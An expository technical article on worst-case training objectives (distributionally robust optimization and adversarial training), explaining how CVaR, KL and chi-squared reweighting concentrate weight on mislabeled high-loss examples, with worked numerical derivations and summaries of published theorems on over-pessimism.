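# Over-pessimism and outlier sensitivity of worst-case training objectives

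## Average-case training, worst-case training and outliers

Standard training fits a machine-learning model by minimizing its average loss over a set of examples. Worst-case training is a family of methods that instead minimize the loss after the most damaging change to those examples that a given rule allows. Its two main branches are distributionally robust optimization (DRO), where the rule allows changes to the distribution of examples, and adversarial training, where it allows a small perturbation of each input. Both can suffer from outlier sensitivity, where mislabeled or corrupted examples distort the fitted model, and over-pessimism, where the rule allows changes so broad or implausible that guarding against them does more harm than good.

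*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces DRO to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf, who asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

### Three objectives in one notation

Take $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an input such as a photograph and $y_i$ is its label, and a model with parameters $\theta$. The loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how badly the model does on one example. For a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the given label. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard method, solves

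$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Each example counts for $1/n$ of the total, whatever its loss.

DRO keeps the loss and changes the distribution over which training averages it. Write $\hat P$ for the empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/n$ on every training example, and $\mathcal U_\rho(\hat P)$ for the uncertainty set, a set of distributions near $\hat P$ whose size is $\rho$. The objective is

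$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal U_\rho(\hat P)} \; \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

Researchers describe the inner maximization as an adversary's move. "Adversary" is usually shorthand for a computation that finds the worst distribution in the set for the current $\theta$, with no hostile party involved. If the set is a ball of radius $\rho = 0$ around $\hat P$, it contains only $\hat P$ and the objective reduces to ERM.

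The adversary's options depend on the measure of nearness used to define the set. In reweighting DRO, this measure is a divergence, a number that grows as the weights depart from $1/n$. Within a limit on this divergence, the adversary can raise the weight of some examples and lower the weight of others, as Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, but it cannot alter or invent examples. A common special case is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, CVaR is the mean of the fifty highest losses.

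Wasserstein DRO lets the adversary move the data. Blanchet and colleagues compare the distribution to a pile of sand. Moving some of it uses an amount of the adversary's budget equal to the mass moved times a function of its start and end points, typically the distance between them. Many versions make this function infinite when a label changes, so that only inputs can move. All the examples share one budget, so the adversary can concentrate it on a few. With 100 examples and an allowed average displacement of 0.1, it can shift every input by 0.1, or shift one input by 10 and leave the other 99 in place.

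Adversarial training gives each input its own allowance. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, here with a finite training set and a radius $r$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le r} \; \ell(\theta; x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

The weights stay at $1/n$ and the labels stay fixed. For images, Mądry and colleagues used the largest change to any single pixel value as the norm, so $r$ caps the change at every pixel. They approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the permitted region if the step has left it.

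*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves that the per-input adversary is a special case of the Wasserstein adversary in which the budget caps the largest displacement instead of the average. Given the same budget, an adversary limited only by the average is more powerful. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) gives the intuition that images close to the decision boundary need only a slight push, so the attacker can use the rest of the budget on images farther away.

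### Reasons for guarding against the worst case

High average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a small group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to show this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), which uses the same dataset, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background in the training data. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ERM model trained to convergence reached 97.3% average test accuracy, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

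Sagawa and colleagues then used group DRO, in which the adversary chooses a mixture of predefined groups. The worst mixture is always a single group, so the objective reduces to the highest group loss. Combined with a strong penalty on large parameters, group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group and 96.6% on average. Compared with the converged ERM model, worst-group accuracy was 24.6 points higher and average accuracy was 0.7 points lower. Without the penalty, the networks fitted the training set perfectly, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, group DRO did no better than ERM on the worst group.

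Group DRO needs to know which group each example belongs to, and this information is often unavailable. The usual argument for CVaR is that it needs only $\alpha$, the smallest group's share of the population. No group's average loss can exceed CVaR, the mean of the worst $\alpha$ fraction of all losses, so reducing CVaR lowers an upper bound on every group's average loss. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives the proof.

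Another reason is that the data a model receives in use may differ from its training data in ways that group proportions do not capture. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a test in which the mix of species within a Waterbirds minority group changed moderately. Most of the existing methods compared lost a notable part of their worst-group accuracy, and one that had been slightly ahead on the original dataset fell by about 34.7%.

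Adversarial training defends against an actual attacker, who can often make an image classifier fail with a change too small for a person to notice. Mądry and colleagues reported that their adversarially trained network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the figure was above 89%.

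### Outliers, hard examples and rare valid examples

All of these methods respond to high loss, and examples can have high loss for quite different reasons. Three terms need to be kept apart:

- An outlier is a training example that does not come from the distribution the model should learn. It may have the wrong label, or the file may be damaged.
- A rare valid example comes from that distribution and has the right label, but belongs to a subpopulation with few members in the training set.
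- A hard example is one that the model fits late or with high loss.

An example can be hard because it is an outlier or because it is rare, but it can also be hard for other reasons. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) separates mislabeled and rare examples from complex ones, which need a richer model or more data than the rest of the dataset does. In a training set that mixes handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, the photographs are the complex examples, regardless of how many there are.

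ImageNet-1k is a widely used collection of photographs in a thousand classes. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), an expert review of its animal images, found that 12.3% of the wildlife images were mislabeled. In the class "crane" (the bird), 22% were mislabeled, and those images showed herons and egrets. Suppose a classifier assigns the label "crane" a probability of 0.05 for each of three photographs from that class. The first shows a great egret, so its label is wrong. The second shows a brown, downy crane chick, one of very few chicks in the class. The third shows an adult crane far off in fog, correctly labeled and not especially unusual, but with an outline that could pass for a heron's. The cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$ for each photograph, so all three are hard, but only the egret is an outlier and only the chick is rare.

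A person looking at the photographs would treat each one differently. The egret should be relabeled or dropped. The chick probably deserves extra weight. The crane in the fog may need more examples like it, or the image may not contain enough information to identify the bird. A training rule can't make these distinctions when its only input is three losses of 3.0.

Real data support the illustration, although high-loss samples can also be hard and correctly labeled. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) varied hardness and label noise separately and found that increasing either one raised the loss and lowered the model's confidence. A filter based on loss and confidence would therefore also remove hard samples with correct labels. *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2021) found both mislabeled and ambiguous pictures among the fifty highest-loss images in the CIFAR-10 training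 set, including some that might be a dog or a bird. The mix of hard and mislabeled samples varies between datasets. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021) used high loss to find difficult but valid photographs and encountered only occasional labeling errors, such as an unlabeled necktie.

*Tripartite* (2022), however, found that easy images with wrong labels had higher losses than hard images, so loss gives some information about which examples are mislabeled. But hard images mislabeled as a similar class had lower losses than the easy mislabeled images, similar to those of correctly labeled hard images. Loss is therefore least helpful for finding errors between similar classes, such as an egret labeled as a crane.

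Even datasets built to study rare groups contain some outliers. The bird photographs in Waterbirds come from a collection called CUB. Some of CUB's species labels were wrong, so *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) introduced a corrected version. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation* includes a test on Waterbirds with corrected labels.

### Two models of contamination

To prove anything about outliers one has to specify how they got into the data. The classic specification is Peter Huber's, from 1964. Training examples are independent draws from

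$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,\tilde P,$$

where $P$ is the distribution the model should learn, $\tilde P$ is an arbitrary distribution, and the contamination fraction $\varepsilon$ is the share of outliers. Zhai and colleagues adopt this model for their analysis of DRO, with $\varepsilon$ below one half.

In the strong contamination model, the adversary inspects a clean sample of $n$ examples and replaces any $\varepsilon n$ of them with whatever it likes. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, notes that this adversary, unlike the one in Huber's model, sees the sample before it acts and can remove good points as well as add bad ones. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes a counterpart for classification, the "nasty" model, in which the adversary may corrupt both inputs and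 labels.

The power to remove points matters most for rare groups. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. A strong adversary with $\varepsilon = 0.012$ could delete all of them, whereas a Huber adversary with the same $\varepsilon$ can only dilute the group. After the deletion, no training method could recover the group from the data.

Labeling errors can fall under either model. If the label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong for every image, Huber's formula fits exactly. It fits less well when particular classes are confused, because labeling an egret as a crane adds a false crane and removes a true egret. If egrets are mislabeled more often than other birds, the correctly labeled data is no longer a representative sample of $P$.

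### Outlier sensitivity without over-pessimism, and the reverse

A training objective is sensitive to outliers when bad examples in the training data have enough influence to damage the model. It is over-pessimistic when the uncertainty set or the radius $r$ covers possibilities too unlikely or too extreme to be worth guarding against. A drop in average accuracy is not enough to establish over-pessimism, as the Waterbirds figures show, because it also matters what the model gained in exchange.

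Average-case objectives can also be sensitive to outliers. The mean minimizes the average squared distance to the data, so it is a simple form of ERM, and Kamath notes that corrupting a single data point can make its error arbitrarily large. Ninety-nine temperature readings of 20 degrees and one typing error of 20,000 have a mean of 219.8 and a median of 20. Minimizing the average squared distance is not pessimistic, since the uncertainty set contains only the empirical distribution.

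Over-pessimism can also occur without outliers. Suppose 10,000 photographs all have correct labels and the smallest group of interest makes up 5% of them, or 500 photographs. An engineer who trains with CVaR at $\alpha = 0.001$ minimizes the mean loss over only the ten photographs with the highest loss, and so trains the model for a distribution that contains only cranes in fog. A larger $\alpha$ would help, but cleaning the data would not, because the labels are already correct. In the temperature example, there is no uncertainty set left to shrink, so the remedy is to deal with the typing error.

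Kuhn and colleagues write that concern about over-pessimism prompted researchers to study DRO. Robust optimization, a related method that prepares for the single worst outcome in a set, treats every outcome in that set alike and can be too conservative for practical use. Early DRO research had a similar problem because its sets contained every distribution with a given mean and variance, including implausible ones. This led researchers to use balls around the empirical distribution, which are now standard. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a broad divergence ball can still produce "overly pessimistic models".

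Over-pessimism and outlier sensitivity often occur together. Zhai and colleagues observe that outliers are more concentrated in the worst portion of a training set than in the whole set, so an adversary that focuses on a very small portion is likely to magnify errors in the data.

The obvious repair for outliers also pulls against the purpose of DRO, and Blanchet and colleagues explain the conflict by the order of events. DRO assumes that the training data are sound and that the world may change after the model is fitted. Robust statistics, the field that grew out of work like Huber's, assumes that the damage happened before fitting and that the model will face the clean distribution. Its natural objective is therefore optimistic:

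$$\min_\theta \; \min_{Q \in \mathcal R(\hat P)} \; \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal R(\hat P)$ is a set of distributions that the data might have come from before the contamination. If both adjustments work by reweighting, the pessimistic objective tends to raise the weight of an example with unusually high loss and the optimistic one tends to lower it. The mislabeled egret and the crane chick, each with a loss of 3.0, go up together or down together.

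## Derivations: how reweighting puts weight on high-loss examples

The egret and the chick had equal losses. When losses differ, as they usually do, the adversary's weights depend on the size of the gap and on the divergence that limits the reweighting.

Ten training examples are enough to show how reweighting puts weight on high-loss examples. Eight are easy, with a loss of 0.2 each. One is a valid rare example with a loss of 1.0, and one is mislabeled, with a loss of 4.0. If the loss is cross-entropy, the model gives the recorded labels probabilities of about 0.82, 0.37 and 0.018, respectively. The totals below would be the same with a thousand copies of each example.

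ERM gives every example, including the mislabeled one, a weight of 0.10. Its objective is the plain mean, $(8 \times 0.2 + 1.0 + 4.0)/10 = 0.66$.

The weights affect training by multiplying each example's gradient. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) write the gradient of the DRO objective as $\sum_i q_i^* \nabla_\theta \ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $q_i^*$ is its weight in the worst distribution for the current $\theta$. Their algorithm recomputes the weights at every step, so they can change as the model trains. If the model fits the wrong label, that example's loss falls and some of its weight moves to other examples.

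### The adversary's problem and its dual

Hold $\theta$ fixed and let $w_i = n q_i$ be the factor by which the adversary multiplies example $i$'s original weight, so that $w_i = 1$ is ERM. Each divergence corresponds to a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, and the adversary solves

$$\max_{w \ge 0} \; \frac1n \sum_i w_i \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac1n \sum_i f(w_i) \le \rho, \quad \frac1n \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

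The standard way to solve this is to put a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on divergence and a price $\nu$ on total weight. The problem then splits into one small problem per example: choose $w_i$ to maximize $w_i(\ell_i - \nu) - \lambda f(w_i)$. Where $f$ is smooth and $w_i$ is positive, the solution satisfies

$$f'(w_i) = \frac{\ell_i - \nu}{\lambda}.$$

Since $f$ is convex, $f'$ never decreases, so an example with a higher loss never gets a lower weight. The three weight formulas come from the same calculation, each with a different $f$.

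Adding up the small problems and choosing the prices that give the lowest total yields the dual form:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0,\, \nu} \; \frac1n \sum_i \lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell_i - \nu}{\lambda}\right) + \lambda\rho + \nu, \qquad f^*(u) = \sup_{t \ge 0}\{ut - f(t)\}.$$

Kuhn and colleagues prove that for an empirical distribution, under mild conditions, this minimization has the same value as the adversary's problem. We can therefore replace the maximization over $n$ weights with a minimization over two numbers, and solve it together with the minimization over $\theta$. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the combined problem is convex too.

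### CVaR: a cap on every weight

For CVaR, $f$ is zero when $w$ lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and infinite otherwise. Divergence costs nothing up to the cap, so the adversary gives the full $1/\alpha$ to every example whose loss exceeds a threshold $\eta$ (here the price $\nu$) and nothing to those below it. The result is $1/\alpha$ times the original weight on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. The dual simplifies to

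$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha} \cdot \frac1n \sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+ \right\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero.

Zhai and colleagues identify the best threshold $\eta$ as the loss that a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples exceed. This is because raising $\eta$ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and lowers the second by the same amount times the share of examples with losses above $\eta$, divided by $\alpha$. The two changes cancel when that share equals $\alpha$.

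Set $\alpha = 0.2$ in the example. The cap is $w = 5$, or a weight of $5/10 = 0.50$. The adversary gives 0.50 to the mislabeled example, then the remaining 0.50 to the rare one, and the objective is $0.5 \times 4.0 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 2.5$. The dual agrees: with $\eta = 0.2$ it gives $0.2 + 5 \times (3.8 + 0.8)/10 = 2.5$. (Any $\eta$ from 0.2 to 1.0 gives the same value, because exactly two of the ten losses lie above the gap.)

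### Kullback-Leibler: exponential weights

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses $f(t) = t \log t - t + 1$, whose derivative is $\log t$. The condition above becomes $\log w_i = (\ell_i - \nu)/\lambda$, and after normalization

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\tau)}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is now a temperature, written $\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the highest losses, and raising it brings the weights back toward $1/n$. Every example keeps some weight. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that if the user fixes the radius $\rho$ instead of the temperature, a binary search finds the matching $\tau$.

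At $\tau = 1$ the mislabeled example contributes $e^{4} \approx 54.6$ to the denominator, the rare one $e^{1} \approx 2.7$, and the eight easy ones together $8e^{0.2} \approx 9.8$. The total is 67.1, so the mislabeled example gets a weight of $54.6/67.1 \approx 0.81$. The expected loss under these weights is about 3.32, and the radius that produces this temperature is about 1.42.

The rare example gets $2.7/67.1 \approx 0.04$, down from 0.10 under ERM. Its loss is above the average of 0.66, but an example gains weight here only if its loss exceeds $\nu = \tau \log(\tfrac1n \sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}) \approx 1.90$. That threshold is so high almost entirely because of the mislabeled example.

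### Chi-squared: weights proportional to the excess loss

The chi-squared divergence uses $f(t) = (t-1)^2/2$, so $f'(t) = t - 1$ and $w_i = 1 + (\ell_i - \nu)/\lambda$, or zero if that is negative. Writing $\eta = \nu - \lambda$ turns this into

$$w_i = \frac{(\ell_i - \eta)_+}{\lambda}.$$

The weight is proportional to the loss above a threshold. Duchi and Namkoong eliminate $\lambda$ from the dual, which leaves

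$$\min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \sqrt{1 + 2\rho}\,\sqrt{\tfrac1n \textstyle\sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+^2} \right\}.$$

As with CVaR, only losses above $\eta$ enter the objective. But squaring them makes a large excess count for more than several small ones.

Zhai and colleagues set the radius to $\rho = \tfrac12(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, which for $\alpha = 0.2$ is $\tfrac12 \times 4^2 = 8$. Moving all the weight onto one of ten examples means $w = 10$ for that example and $w = 0$ for the other nine, at a divergence of $\tfrac{1}{10}\left(\tfrac{81}{2} + 9 \times \tfrac12\right) = 4.5$. This is below 8, so the limit no longer restricts the adversary. The mislabeled example gets all the weight, 1.0, and the objective is its loss, 4.0. The dual gives the same answer. For $\eta$ between 1.0 and 4.0, it equals $\eta + \sqrt{17}\,(4-\eta)/\sqrt{10} \approx \eta + 1.30\,(4 - \eta)$, which falls as $\eta$ rises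 and reaches 4.0 at $\eta = 4.0$.

Part of this result comes from the choice of radius. A group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data has $w = 1/\alpha$ inside the group and 0 outside, so its chi-squared divergence from the whole is $\tfrac12(1/\alpha - 1)$. For $\alpha = 0.2$ that is 2. A radius of 2 is therefore enough for the ball to contain every group of that size, and a radius of 8 only gives the adversary more reweightings to choose from.

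At $\rho = 2$ no weight reaches zero, and the solution has a closed form that Blanchet and colleagues derive for small balls:

$$w_i = 1 + \sqrt{2\rho}\;\frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{\sigma},$$

with $\bar\ell = 0.66$ the mean loss and $\sigma \approx 1.14$ its standard deviation. For the mislabeled example this gives $1 + 2 \times 3.34/1.14 \approx 6.9$, a weight of 0.69. The objective is $0.66 + 2 \times 1.14 \approx 2.94$.

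| Objective | Mislabeled example (loss 4.0) | Rare example (loss 1.0) | Each easy example (loss 0.2) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Chi-squared, $\rho = 2$ | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 2.94 |
| KL, $\tau = 1$ | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3.32 |
| Chi-squared, $\rho = 8$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

DRO is supposed to help the rare example, but a stronger adversary does not always give that example more weight. Under chi-squared DRO, its weight rises to about 0.17 near $\rho = 3.1$, then falls to zero at $\rho = 4.5$, where the mislabeled example has all the weight. CVaR gives the rare example the most weight in this comparison because it caps the mislabeled example's weight at one half.

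The cap also makes CVaR's weights depend only on the ranking of the losses. If the mislabeled example's loss doubled to 8.0, its CVaR weight would stay at 0.50, though the objective would rise to 4.5. Its KL weight at the same temperature would go from 0.81 to above 0.99.

The Cressie-Read family of divergences, which has a parameter $k$, connects CVaR, KL and chi-squared. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) is a recent study of this family. For $k$ above 1, the weights are proportional to $(\ell_i - \eta)_+^{1/(k-1)}$. Chi-squared is $k = 2$, CVaR is the limit as $k$ goes to infinity, and KL is the limit as $k$ falls to 1. A lower $k$ makes the weights grow faster with loss. Duchi and Namkoong add that over a whole population, rather than a finite sample, the KL objective is finite only if the average of an exponential of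 the loss is finite, which is demanding when the losses have a long tail.

A small radius makes the problem milder but does not remove it. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) show in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that for a small ball of any smooth divergence, DRO is approximately ERM plus a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. The mislabeled example accounts for 86% of the variance in the ten losses ($3.34^2 = 11.16$ out of a total squared deviation of 12.96). At $\rho = 0.02$ its weight is only 0.16, compared with 0.11 for the rare example, but it still gains about ten times as much weight as the rare example does.

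### The share of CVaR weight that outliers take

The CVaR result generalizes easily. Suppose outliers make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training set and have the highest losses. No example can have more than $1/\alpha$ times its original weight, so together the outliers can have at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. If $\varepsilon < \alpha$, the adversary gives them all of that before it moves on to the next-highest losses. If $\varepsilon \ge \alpha$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ consists entirely of outliers. Their share of the weight is therefore

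$$\min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right).$$

In the ten examples, this ratio is $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$. When some outliers have moderate losses, like an egret that the model also takes for a crane, the numerator shrinks to the fraction of the training set that is both an outlier and among the worst $\alpha$.

CVaR's guarantee for a group requires an $\alpha$ no larger than the group's share of the data, so protecting a smaller group requires a smaller $\alpha$, which puts more weight on outliers. If 1% of the labels in a dataset like Waterbirds were wrong and had the highest losses, CVaR with $\alpha = 0.0117$, the share of waterbirds on land, would put about 85% of its weight on those examples, compared with 1% under ERM. If slightly more than 1.17% of the labels were wrong, again with the highest losses, the rare group would get no weight.

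Chi-squared DRO can be worse when outliers are few. To give the outliers a total weight $s$ at the lowest divergence, the adversary spreads $s$ evenly over them and $1-s$ evenly over the rest, which costs $(s-\varepsilon)^2 / \big(2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big)$. Setting this equal to $\rho$ gives the most they can take:

$$s = \min\left(1,\; \varepsilon + \sqrt{2\rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

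The adversary reaches this ceiling if all the outliers have one loss and all the other examples share a lower one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\rho = 8$, the ceiling is about 0.41. CVaR at the corresponding $\alpha = 0.2$ would give the same outliers a total weight of 0.05. The difference comes from the square root, which shrinks more slowly than $\varepsilon$.

Both formulas describe the weights for a given $\theta$. Training then moves $\theta$ to reduce the heavily weighted losses. In one of Duchi and Namkoong's examples, they estimate a mean by squared error from a mixture of populations with different centers and equal noise. ERM finds the average of the centers weighted by population size. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the CVaR estimate moves to the center of the smallest ball that contains all the centers, regardless of population sizes. They intend this to protect small populations,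 but it has the same effect when the small population consists of errors. If we add equal noise around the true 20 degrees and the mistyped 20,000 in the earlier temperature readings, the ERM estimate stays at 219.8, while the CVaR limit is 10,010. The CVaR limit would be the same if only one reading in a million were mistyped.

### Divergence DRO as ERM with a steeper loss

Hu and colleagues express the same sensitivity in terms of the loss function. Let $z$ be the model's real-valued output, such as the score that a two-class classifier compares with zero. They call a loss $\ell_{\text{steep}}$ steeper than $\ell$ if

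$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial z} = h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}$$

for some function $h$ that is non-negative, never decreases and is not constant. The derivative is the force with which an example pulls on the model's output. A steeper loss multiplies that force by a factor that grows, or at least does not shrink, as the example's loss increases.

They prove in their Theorem 3 that a stationary point (a $\theta$ where the gradient is zero) of divergence DRO with loss $\ell$ is also a stationary point of ordinary ERM with some steeper loss. The result holds for linear models and deep networks, provided the output is a single real number.

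The proof uses the ordering of the weights. Suppose example $j$ had a lower loss than example $k$ but a higher weight. Swapping the two weights would still satisfy both constraints, because each is a sum over examples, and would raise the adversary's objective by $(w_j - w_k)(\ell_k - \ell_j)/n > 0$, so the original weights can't have been the worst ones. If two losses are equal, the adversary can average their weights without breaking the divergence limit, since $f$ is convex. The weights at the stationary point are therefore a non-decreasing function of the loss, $w_i = h(\ell_i)$. The DRO gradient is the sum of $h(\ell_i)\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial z}\,\nabla_\theta z_i$, which is the ERM gradient for the loss whose derivative is $h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}$.

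The function $h$ depends on the losses at that stationary point, so the theorem doesn't give a fixed replacement loss that one could write down before training. Two stationary points may correspond to different steeper losses.

For KL weights at a fixed temperature, though, the replacement loss can be written explicitly. Take two-class classification with the logistic loss $\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the score $z$ with its sign flipped if the label is negative. At $\tau = 1$ the weights are proportional to $e^{\ell} = 1 + e^{-m}$. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has magnitude $e^{-m}/(1 + e^{-m})$. Multiplying it by the unnormalized weight $1 + e^{-m}$ gives $e^{-m}$, the gradient magnitude of the exponential loss. AdaBoost, an older algorithm that repeatedly raises the weight of misclassified examples, minimizes this loss, and Blanchet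 and colleagues list it among the methods that DRO recovers.

If the ten losses are logistic, the gradient of each example's loss with respect to its margin under ERM has magnitude 0.98 for the mislabeled example, 0.63 for the rare one and 0.18 for each easy one. The mislabeled example accounts for 32% of the total, and its gradient magnitude can never exceed 1, however large its loss. Under the exponential loss at the same margins, the magnitudes are 53.6, 1.7 and 0.2, and the mislabeled example accounts for 94% of the total.

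Regression usually has no such limit, even before reweighting. With squared error $\tfrac12 e^2$, an example's pull is proportional to its error $e$, so an error of 10 pulls five times as hard as an error of 2. If the chi-squared threshold is zero, the weights are proportional to $e^2$, the pull grows as $e^3$, and the ratio becomes 125. The equivalent steeper loss is the fourth power of the error.

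The benefit to the user differs between the two settings. Regression normally uses the same loss in training and in deployment, so minimizing the worst-case squared error protects against the shifts in the ball, as measured by squared error. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this benefit but warn that the user must make sure the data contain no outliers.

A classifier trains on a surrogate such as the logistic loss, but its users care about the error rate. Lowering the mislabeled example's loss from 4.0 to 1.0 would improve the DRO objective considerably without changing any prediction, because at a loss of 1.0 the model still gives the recorded label a probability of only 0.37. Hu and colleagues also show that, for common convex losses and under a condition that KL weights always meet, the steeper loss remains classification-calibrated. So with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, minimizing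 it gives the classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution, which is also the target of ordinary ERM. With support from two further theorems, they conclude that the harm divergence DRO does to a classifier through outliers outweighs the benefit of robustness. Theorem 3 alone does not establish this, because a model with limited capacity has to trade some errors against others, and a steeper loss can change which ones it makes, possibly in favor of a rare group.

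## Arguments: when guarding against the worst case is too pessimistic

Sensitivity to outliers is one argument against divergence DRO. Hu and colleagues also argue that it can fail to protect a classifier even when every training label is correct. Their first theorem is about the error rate, and their second is about the surrogate losses that training minimizes in its place.

### Worst-case error rates rank classifiers by ordinary error rates

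The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Theorem 1 applies to any two classifiers and a divergence ball of positive radius. If the first classifier's worst-case error rate is below 1, that rate is lower than the second's exactly when the first classifier's ordinary error rate is also lower.

The proof starts from the fact that only two loss values occur. Let $p$ be a classifier's error rate. As in the steeper-loss proof, the adversary can average its weights over examples with equal losses, here all the misclassified examples and separately all the correct ones. If the misclassified examples have total weight $s$, each one therefore has $s/p$ times its original weight, and the divergence is

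$$D(s,p) = p\,f\!\left(\frac{s}{p}\right) + (1-p)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-s}{1-p}\right).$$

The worst-case error rate is the largest $s$ for which $D(s,p) \le \rho$. It depends on the classifier only through $p$.

It remains to show that a higher $p$ gives a higher $s$. Suppose a classifier with error rate $p$ has a worst-case error rate $s < 1$, and compare it with a classifier that has a higher error rate $p'$. If $p' \ge s$, the worst-case rate of the second classifier is above $s$, because the adversary can always raise its error rate above $p'$ unless $p'$ is already 1. If $p' < s$, hold $s$ fixed. $D$ is convex in $p$ and equals zero at $p = s$, so it falls as the error rate rises from $p$ toward $s$. $D$ is therefore below $\rho$ at $p'$, and the adversary can raise the second classifier's error rate above $s$ before $D$ reaches $\rho$. Once $s$ reaches 1 it cannot rise further, so every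 classifier with the same or a higher error rate also has a worst-case rate of 1.

This ranking does not depend on which photographs a classifier gets wrong. In an invented test set of 10,000 bird photographs, 100 show waterbirds on land. Classifier A misclassifies 1,000 photographs, including all 100 of those. Classifier B misclassifies 1,200, or 12% of every group. With the chi-squared divergence and $\rho = 0.25$, the formula $s = p + \sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}$ gives a worst-case error rate of 31.2% for A and 35.0% for B, so A ranks higher even though it gets every waterbird on land wrong. Hu and colleagues conclude that tuning a model by its worst-case error rate selects the settings with the lowest ordinary error rate.

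The same reasoning weakens the usual argument for CVaR. For the 0-1 loss, CVaR is $\min(1, p/\alpha)$, where $p$ is the average error rate, and it bounds the error rate of every group with a share of at least $\alpha$. But this bound holds for any classifier, since at worst all the errors fall in one group, and for a given $\alpha$ only a lower $p$ reduces it. On Waterbirds, the converged ERM model had an average error of 2.7%, and the rarest group made up 1.2% of the training data. At that $\alpha$ the bound is 100%, while the actual error on the worst group was 40%.

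### Surrogate losses with an unrestricted model

Training uses a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, so Theorem 1 doesn't settle what DRO training returns. Theorem 2 addresses this under strong assumptions:

- The function $f$ is differentiable, which includes KL and chi-squared but excludes CVaR.
- The model can represent any measurable function of the input.
- The learner knows the training distribution itself, not just a sample from it.
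- The loss is classification-calibrated and treats the classes symmetrically. The logistic, hinge, exponential and softmax cross-entropy losses all qualify.

Under these assumptions, at least one DRO solution is the Bayes classifier of the training distribution, which predicts the most probable label for each input. Every DRO solution agrees with this classifier wherever the worst-case distribution has any mass. With KL and a bounded loss, the weights are never zero, so all the solutions agree with it everywhere.

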